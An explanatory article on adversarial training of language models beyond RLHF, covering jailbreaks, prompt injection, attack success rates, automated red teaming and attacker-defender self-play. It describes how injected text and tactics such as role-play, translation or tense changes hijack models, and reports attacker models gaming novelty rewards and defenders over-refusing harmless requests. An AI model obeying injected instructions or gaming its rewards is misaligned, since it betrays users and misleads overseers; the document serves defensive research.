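# Adversarial training methods beyond RLHF in the development of large language models

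## Preference learning, adversarial training and the attacks they address

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through further training, the best-known part of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes the model towards answers that people prefer. Adversarial training is a different family of methods that train a model on inputs a person or program has chosen because they make it fail. The aim is for the model to stop failing on those inputs and, ideally, on similar ones. Developers use the two together because a model that answers ordinary users well can still give bad answers to someone who tries to get them.

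### From text prediction to RLHF

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model asked about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering.

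Supervised fine-tuning deals with this. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Writing answers is slow, though, and people can usually say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write the best one. So contractors also ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to turn those rankings into scores. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

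$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point then means a predicted 73% chance that a labeller would prefer that answer. The scores are a rough guide: the reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of the labellers they had learned from and about 70% of other labellers' choices. The labellers themselves agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

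In the last stage the model writes its own answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $D$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and grows large when the new model often produces text that the starting model would almost never produce. The penalty is needed because the reward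 model only approximates human judgement, and training too hard to raise its score leads to answers that score well but read badly. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase the reward. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining to recover performance lost on standard language tests.

The recipe worked well for its purpose. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Lambert describes current pipelines that combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

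### The prompts that training does not contain

The objective is weak against attacks because it samples prompts only from the training set ($x\sim D$). It rewards good answers to those prompts, weighted by how often they occur, and does not constrain answers to any others. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and few such customers are attackers. During training, OpenAI also had its labellers put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful, and left the harder choices about refusal to later work.

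Good behaviour spreads beyond the training prompts, but nothing in the objective guarantees this. InstructGPT often followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its training data. Refusals in particular spread unevenly. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points to models that refuse a request but comply when it is put in the past tense or in a less common language.

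A larger change of setting produces a larger gap. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models five hazardous tasks, first as text requests and then as instructions to a robot under the model's control. In simulation, refusals fell from 73% of the text requests to between 18% and 25%, depending on how the model controlled the robot. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every text request but none of its trials on a physical robot. Poor perception explains only part of the drop. Some models never recognised the dangerous object, but refusals stayed at 18% even when the prompt listed the objects by name. The study is small, with one wording per task, and its models had been through much more than plain RLHF, so the results bear on safety training in text generally. The failures occurred with almost no adversarial prompting.

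### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training changes what the model has to do well on. Instead of the average prompt, it takes the worst version of each prompt that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right].$$

$L$ is the loss, which is high when the model behaves badly on an input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change while the model is held fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that loss as small as possible. If a trainer could drive the inner maximum close to zero on every input, no allowed attack would work.

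Adversarial training comes from image classification, where Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 trained classifiers on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the min-max objective central to the method.

With images, a computer can tackle the inner problem directly. Pixel values vary smoothly, so calculus gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The attack changes the image slightly in that direction, brings it back within the allowed limits if necessary, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times around individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggests that a short search finds about as high a loss as any method of this kind can. Even so, their classifier for small colour photographs was right only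 46% of the time against the strongest attack they ran.

Text takes away each of the things that made this feasible. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper sceptical of the whole field's progress, set out the difficulties:

- Tokens are discrete. The gradient may point to a spot between two words where no word exists, so a program has to try substitutions, and the number of possible prompts is practically endless.
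- $S$ has no natural boundary. An altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat, or the attack proves nothing. A harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so any text at all counts as an allowed attack.
- $L$ has no formula. Researchers substitute something they can compute, such as the probability that the answer opens with words of agreement, or ask another model to judge the harm.

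Rando and colleagues concluded that automated optimisation over text comes close to random search and that human experts still found the strongest attacks. The second conclusion now looks dated. *GPT-Red* (2026), by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an attacker model that succeeded in more scenarios than human testers on one set of attack problems. This model improves the search but does not solve the inner maximum. Any attack found by search gives only a lower bound on the most damage a prompt could do, so a language model that resists every attack found so far still lacks the guarantee the formula seems to promise.

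Practical methods approximate the maximum in different ways. Some use collections of attack prompts, and some train an attacker alongside the model. Others perturb the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which can be optimized with gradients, unlike the text itself. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the reason for this approach as the large amount of computation needed to search over actual prompts.

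Even with a perfect search for attacks, the outer expectation still runs over a finite set $D$, as it does in RLHF. Hu and colleagues split the error into two parts, one from missing the worst attack near a training example and the other from training examples that cover too little of natural language. They argue that existing methods focus on the first and neglect the second, and that this is why a model can withstand an elaborate optimised string but fail against a change of tense.

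### Other things called adversarial

The word "adversarial" has two other uses in machine learning that are easy to confuse with attacks on a model's inputs. In one, a critic model looks for faults in another model's answer, and developers can use what it finds to improve the training signal. The critic challenges the output, and the prompt may be ordinary.

Goodfellow also introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, with another group of colleagues. These networks train a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real photographs. Each learns from the other's mistakes, and the mathematics is again a minimum over one player and a maximum over the other. Training an attacker model and a defender model together takes a similar form, but the developer wants a defender that withstands hostile input rather than a generator whose images look real.

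### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer's policy forbids. For example, if a developer forbids its model to reveal the endings of new films, a user who learns an ending by asking for a short story with the same plot has jailbroken the model.

Prompt injection turns on who is giving the orders. Companies that build on a language model usually give it standing instructions, and developers train models to rank instructions by source: the system's first, then those of the company building the product, then the user's, with text from web pages and other tools at the bottom. A prompt injection is text that makes the model disobey a higher-ranking instruction. Wallace and colleagues distinguish two forms:

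- In a direct injection the text comes from the user. A bookshop tells its assistant to discuss only books, and a customer persuades it to plan a picnic.
- In an indirect injection the text is hidden in content that the model reads while working. A user asks for a summary of a recipe page, a line on the page tells any AI reader to praise a certain brand of flour, and the summary duly praises the flour.

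An injected instruction can be harmless in itself, such as a request to plan a picnic or praise flour, so a model trained only to recognise harmful requests would have no reason to refuse it. To resist injection, a model must track where an instruction came from, which training against jailbreaks alone does not necessarily teach. Indirect injection also victimises a user who did nothing wrong in asking for a summary.

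### Attack success rate

The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate. Despite the name, it usually counts goals and not individual attacks. A tester takes $n$ goals, allows up to $K$ attempts at each, and reports the share of goals reached at least once. $K$ matters enormously. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

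With $p = 1\%$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). To hold the hundred-attempt figure down to 5%, a defender would have to reduce $p$ to about one in two thousand.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily this misleads. One published comparison reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack was allowed 392 sampled answers per goal and the older one only one. They also sent plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta. Fifty tries at a very high randomness setting gave a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best attack. Different judges produced the two figures, so they are only roughly comparable.

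Real attempts depart from the formula in two ways, with opposite effects. First, goals differ in difficulty, so a failed attempt suggests that the goal is hard and that the next attempt will probably fail too. If half the goals have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts per goal reach only about 43% of the goals instead of 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of spread in jailbreak tests of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of at least one success approached 100% exponentially fast as attempts increased. The average over prompts rose much more slowly because a few prompts were very resistant.

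In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads each refusal and revises the next attempt accordingly, so the chance of success can rise from one try to the next. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker model making independent attempts with the same model building on its earlier ones, and the second approach succeeded more often for the same number of queries. Evaluators therefore can't infer a persistent attacker's success rate from a single-attempt rate and have to measure it by running successive attempts.

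An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged, usually by a program. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested three small open models with an attack that translates requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, many of the supposed successes were just translations of the request back into English.

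Comparisons can also mislead when the same judge is used throughout. If a judge catches a share $t$ of true successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate averages $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$ when the true rate is $\alpha$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The same could happen when comparing a model before and after adversarial training, since the training may change how the model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses.

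## Training on attack prompts written by people and models

The most direct way to approximate the worst case is to collect prompts that make a model fail and train on them. Researchers and developers choose an outcome the model must not produce, write prompts that may produce it, run the model on them, judge the answers and keep the prompts that worked. They train the model on these prompts and can then repeat the process on the retrained model. People can write the prompts, or a model or search program can, which is called automated red teaming. Companies also use this process on released products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its use on the agent in the Atlas browser.

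### How an attack becomes training data

In the recipe example, a hidden line gets a model to praise a certain flour. The trainer then has a prompt and a bad answer, and can use them in three ways.

One way to train on an attack prompt is to add a demonstration of a good answer, here a summary of the recipe that leaves the flour out, and fine-tune the model to reproduce it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own demonstrations. They asked it to rewrite hijacked runs so that the agent finishes the user's task, ignores the injected one and explains why each action serves the user. They chose only runs in which the agent had completed both tasks, because refusing outright in those cases would throw away useful work. Demonstrations don't show the model which of its own answers to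 avoid, and for an agent that works in many steps, they cover only the situations that come up in them.

A preference pair adds the missing contrast. The good summary is the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is the one the model actually gave. Such pairs can train a reward model, as in RLHF, or they can train the model directly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

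$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss with a different score. An answer now scores higher the more its probability has grown since training began, so the loss falls as the good answer's score rises relative to the bad one's.

If the preferred answer is always a refusal, though, the model may start refusing harmless requests. Tava (2026) guarded against this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* when training Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round used up to 64 pairs that favoured a short refusal over a harmful answer, and up to 32 pairs from harmless requests that favoured the original model's answer over a refusal. After twelve rounds, the refusal rate on harmless requests had risen by at most 3.6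 percentage points across three runs.

The trainer can also discard the bad answer, keep only the attack prompt and a way of grading answers to it, and apply reinforcement learning as in RLHF. This method does not require anyone to supply a good answer. In their main training stage, He and colleagues gave an agent one reward for not carrying out the injected task and another for completing the user's task. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious does not earn the second reward. A judge model gave a smaller third reward for reasoning that checked each action against the user's request.

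The drawback is that the two main rewards depend only on the outcome of the whole run. In some of the failures He and colleagues inspected, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but still followed it. In others, it refused to use data the user's task required. He and colleagues suggest grading individual steps, which would need much more detailed checks.

### From single searches to repeated rounds

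In 2022 three groups worked on different parts of this loop. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the search for attack prompts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, wrote opening questions for a chatbot that was also built on Gopher, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. Gopher produced half a million questions from a one-line prompt. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but because questions were so easy to generate, this still yielded 18,444 failures.

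Perez and colleagues used the failures mainly for diagnosis, for example to identify text that a developer could remove from the training corpus. They also found that automated and human attackers ask different kinds of questions. Of the questions that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions Gopher generated.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Showing two answers gave the worker two chances to catch a failure, and each choice produced a preference pair. Anthropic trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for RLHF. In tests on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters,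 larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while models without this training showed no such trend.

A fourth type of model was the hardest to attack at every size. It generated sixteen answers and offered the two that the reward model rated least harmful. However, much of its safety came from being evasive. A reward model that scores only harmlessness will rate an assistant highly even if it helps nobody, so Anthropic also trained its reward model on helpfulness comparisons.

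In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which someone gets injured. People then searched for injurious passages that the classifier missed, using a tool that highlighted influential words, and the researchers added those passages to the training data. The classifier became more robust to these attacks and did no worse on about 100,000 new passages collected without any attacker. But attackers could still find failures, and the researchers called for stronger and more varied attacks.

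They also credited much of the reliability to a strict threshold. The system could reject many acceptable continuations and still write a good story. A chat assistant can't reject acceptable answers as freely, because users usually need an answer to the particular question they asked.

None of this work addresses what happens after the model changes. The comparisons behind Anthropic's reward model came from attacks on an earlier assistant restrained only by a prompt, and attacks that beat that assistant may miss the weaknesses of its successor. In *MART*, Ge and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the cycle of attack and training. In each round, an attacker model wrote new prompts for the current version of the target, and the researchers used reward models to select training examples for both. After four rounds, violations had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model and by 53.7% according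 to human evaluators, with no loss of helpfulness. The human figure is probably more reliable, because reward models had also been used to select the training data, and the target may have learned to give responses that scored well but that people did not find safe.

Repeated rounds of training need a steady supply of attacks. OpenAI says it automated the search for them because human red teamers find valuable examples, but not in the volume or variety that training requires. Later systems train an attacker and a defender at the same time.

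### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

Automation makes it easier to produce many attack prompts than to produce varied ones. Perez and colleagues also trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose from 3.7% to more than 40%, but it repeated one successful theme, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A heavier penalty for drifting from the original model, of the kind used in RLHF, preserved more variety but lowered the success rate. With the heaviest of the three penalties tested, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of human attackers.

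The arithmetic of the training explains the repetition. Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal and compares them with one another. Attack $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not, and the update depends on its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one attack in sixteen works. Its advantage is nearly 4, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The attacker becomes much more likely to write something like the winner and slightly less likely to write any of the rest, including those that came close by a different route. Now suppose all sixteen work because they all use the same trick. Every advantage is zero, and nothing in the reward encourages the attacker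 to look for a second trick.

Tava measured the narrowing in a 14-billion-parameter attacker model rewarded only for success. For each goal, Tava divided the average distance between numerical representations of the attacks by the same average for the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, this ratio had fallen by more than a third, to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while first-attempt success against the original defender had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the attacks first became more varied, with the ratio reaching 1.66 in one, so a check early in training could have missed the problem.

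The attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected from people may also be repetitive, since about 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of them.

Merging collections of attack prompts does not necessarily add much variety in technique. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, combined twenty public datasets of prompt injections and had 444,498 attack instructions left after removing exact duplicates, a rule that keeps reworded copies. The version of their taxonomy that they used in later work has only 34 techniques for constructing an injection, so most of those instructions must share their techniques with many others.

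That later work, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), compares the two aims directly. It attacked an open model on AgentDojo, a public test bed in which agents handle everyday jobs such as banking and travel. One search kept refining an attack already known to be strong, while another tried every technique in the taxonomy and then reworked the failures. Each was allowed 529 attempts. The first succeeded in 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques, and the second succeeded in 42.9% using 31. Judging by attack success rate alone would favor the first search, even though the second found eleven more techniques that the model needed to learn to resist.

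### Paying the attacker for variety

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits automated red teaming into two steps. In the first, a language model writes a long list of varied goals, each with its own test of success. A goal might be to make an assistant urge its user to exercise daily, and the test is a yes-or-no question about whether the answer does so. The model can also extract goals from existing collections of attacks written by people. Nothing has to work as an attack at this stage, so the model can make the list as varied as possible.

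In the second step, reinforcement learning trains an attacker to reach these goals. An attacker with one general reward, such as a score for offensiveness, can earn it with the same answer every time. The separate tests prevent this by requiring different results, such as exercise advice on one task and a pirate accent on the next.

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI noticed that the attacker still relied on a small set of tactics even when its goals varied. They let it make several attempts in a row, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded each new one for both succeeding and differing from those before it. They measured difference mainly by style and tactics, so changing only the subject earned little reward. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods and remained effective, both as jailbreaks and as indirect prompt injections.

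An attacker model rewarded for novelty can exploit a poor measure of novelty, just as a chat model can exploit a poor reward model. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen et al., 2025) reports this problem in RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns entirely from its own attempts. RL-Hammer's attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% of the time against GPT-5 with a defence that ranks instructions by source, but it satisfied the novelty measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

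*PISmith* (Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier stage of the same problem. Attacks on a well-defended model succeed so rarely that an attacker can lose its variety before it finds one that works. PISmith adjusts the pressure towards randomness according to the attacker's rewards. This helps the attacker find a first success, but not necessarily many kinds of success.

### When more attacks give a weaker defence

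He et al. found signs that repetitive attacks in the training data can be harmful as well as wasteful. They added attacks from RL-Hammer, which clustered on two known templates, to the training data of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. After training, one family of attacks that the model had not seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

The result looks less bleak across the five test families, where the average fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of those families were the templates RL-Hammer had settled on, so the average partly measures resistance to attacks that were in the training data.

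A November 2026 study introduced a training system called PIPETTE and compared two whole collections of attacks. It came from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, the same three universities behind the work of He and colleagues. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results. The researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. They tested both copies on 40 hard cases, using three attacks that neither had seen.

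| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard cases hijacked after retraining, most successful attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack, and the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

With only 40 cases, chance alone would produce a gap of eight or more about one time in ten if the two results came from independent samples. Both copies faced the same cases, so a proper test would compare them case by case. Three setups out of four is also weak evidence, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. The cases were unusually hard because the researchers picked ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The 19 out of 40 result therefore doesn't show how often such an agent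 would fail in ordinary use.

The study is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes a model worse, but better evidence that size is a poor guide to a collection's value. If the number of attacks were what mattered, one would expect PISmith's collection to have a clear advantage, since it had two-thirds more attacks and came from twice as many tasks.

The researchers blame the gap at least partly on repetition. A tool that finds a working trick, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already finished, reuses it on task after task. Both tools check for variety, but they compare wording, so the same trick can pass when it is reworded. The retrained model is then trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about the others. By the researchers' measure, both collections added little that was new after the early part of training. Repetition is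 a good explanation for why the additional attacks brought no benefit, but a weaker one for why the larger collection did worse, since both tools had the same fault.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE changes both the attack step and the training step of the loop. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool extra reward when a working attack uses a technique it has not found before. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request.

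He and colleagues had described a similar reward in June 2026. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each new injection. The system compresses the descriptions collected so far into a dictionary of recurring elements, and a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well those elements explain the new strategy. With $E$ for this rating, the attacker's variety reward is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1-\frac{E-1}{4}.$$

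A strategy that the dictionary fully explains gets a reward of 0, and one that it barely explains gets 1. Every 50 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary to include successful strategies that rated 1 or 2, so a new strategy earns a high reward only until the next rebuild. The comparison uses descriptions of strategies, not the wording of the attacks, so changing only an attack's capitalization should earn no reward if the models that describe and judge the strategies do so correctly.

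To test the variety reward, He and colleagues trained fresh defenders on the attacks from five successive phases of the search, then measured how often an unseen family of attacks succeeded. The success rate fell from 50% for the first phase's defender to 20% for the last one's when the search used the reward, and rose from 20% to 25% when it didn't. These trends favour the reward, but the run that used it started with a much worse defender, and its final rate was only five points lower.

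Another comparison in the same work, using a single adaptive attack on 40 hard cases, suggests how much each half of the method contributes. Reinforcement learning on fixed attack templates left 20 cases vulnerable. Training on attacks from the variety-seeking search left 7, and adding the rewards for reasoning and for completing the user's task reduced this to 3. Most of the gain came with the new attacks, although their variety may not explain all of it, because a model had also tuned them to succeed.

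PIPETTE's own results are similar. Standard injection attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both of the small models tested. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard cases on the three models that faced them. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of clean tasks before training and 64.95% after. On the 97 clean tasks that He and colleagues used, those percentages would be 60 and 63 tasks, so it is safer to conclude that training did not hurt the agent's performance than that it improved it.

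PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent's reasoning, so its results do not show how much of the protection comes from the variety of attacks. A cleaner test would hold the number of attacks fixed and change only the range of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite one such result for jailbreaks, in which Dabas and colleagues found that a model resisted unseen attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more attack skills. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis leave to future work a comparison of their broad collection with narrower ones, under equal training budgets and against held-out adaptive attacks.

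## Training an attacker and a defender together

Attacks collected against one version of a model become less useful as training changes the model. When a defender trains with GRPO on several answers to the same attack and resists it every time, all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the defender learns nothing more from that attack. A fixed attacker model eventually stops providing a training signal for the same reason, even if many attacks it never tries would still work.

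Freezing the defender and training only the attacker tends to make the attacks repetitive. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classified one such attacker's attacks using a list of 35 known tactics and found that 86.3% of the attacks relied on the same tactic.

When both models learn, attacks that the defender has learned to resist stop earning reward, so the attacker has to find new ones. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes a slow version, in which the trainer periodically fine-tunes the target on the attacks found so far and restarts the attacker from scratch. Other systems switch between updating the attacker and the defender every few steps, or update both at every step. OpenAI trained its GPT-Red attacker alongside several defenders, and Wallace and colleagues found that this produced more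 robust defenders than training against frozen attackers did.

### The rules of the game

In Self-RedTeam, a system built by Liu and colleagues, each round starts from a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed, either disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Both reason before writing, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

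A judge model called WildGuard then decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses points for the harmlessness of its answer and for refusing or complying correctly. With each worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
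| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum. The harmless seeds are there to stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. If half the requests are harmful, that strategy averages one point a round, compared with two for a defender that always chooses correctly. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless, so that the defender continues to see both.

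### Two tactics and one guard

A much smaller game shows how this kind of training can go round in circles. Suppose the attacker has two tactics, role-play and translation, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. These are the attack success rates:

| | Guard against role-play | Guard against translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by role-play | 10% | 80% |
| Attack by translation | 80% | 10% |

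When an attacker and a defender are each trained against the other's latest move, they can end up back where they started. For example, the attacker might begin with role-play attacks and the defender with a guard against them. The attacker switches to translation, and its success rate rises to 80%. The defender switches to guarding against translation, and the rate falls to 10%. The attacker then returns to role-play, and the rate rises to 80% again. The defender responds by returning to its first guard.

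Attacks succeed 45% of the time on average over the cycle, but a developer releases a model from a single point in it. That model guards against only one tactic, and anyone who tries the other succeeds 80% of the time.

To settle down, both sides have to mix. Let $q$ be the probability that the defender guards against role-play. The success rates are then

$$\text{role-play: } 0.1q+0.8(1-q)=0.8-0.7q,$$
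$$\text{translation: } 0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.7q.$$

The attacker will choose the tactic with the higher success rate, so the defender does best by making the two rates equal. Both are 45% at $q=\tfrac12$. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use each tactic half the time. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defence is still poor against repeated attempts. If the defender picks its guard independently each time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time ($1-0.55^{10}$).

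A real defender can learn both guards. Either tactic then succeeds only 10% of the time, which is better for the defender than any mixture. Training against the latest attack can add guards one after another instead of replacing one with another. The circling returns if learning one guard weakens another, which can happen when a model trains only on recent attacks. A real attacker also isn't limited to two tactics, so the defender may never have a complete set of guards.

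### Four research systems

Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues applied it to five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack planned over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%.

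*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method developed at Meta that trains separate attacker and defender models whose goals are not exact opposites. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. In AdvGame, the attacker instead wins when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish does not count as a win.

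AdvGame's judge compares two answers to the same attack and picks the better one, rather than scoring each answer. The defender learns from the pair through DPO, and the attacker learns in the same way from pairs of attacks. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are better at ranking two answers than at giving accurate scores.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%, while Self-RedTeam cut it only to 37.2%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for effective strings, whether or not they are readable. GCG succeeded 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so its defender did not train against unreadable strings.

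*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) also uses two models but updates them in turn with GRPO, freezing one while the other learns. Untrained attackers often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so the attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. An attack that plans over several turns, allowed ten strategies per goal, still achieved 85.4% of its goals, down from 94.9%.

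Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft took a similar approach in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, with a system called AdvGRPO. Their attacker first trains alone against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then alternates with the defender every ten steps. GPT-4.1 also acts as judge, scoring the attacker on whether the answer meets the harmful goal and on whether the attack prompt is coherent and faithful to that goal. The system normalises the two scores separately before combining them, so that a widely varying score does not dominate the other.

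All four groups tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on WildJailbreak, with these results before and after training:

| System | Judge used in the test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

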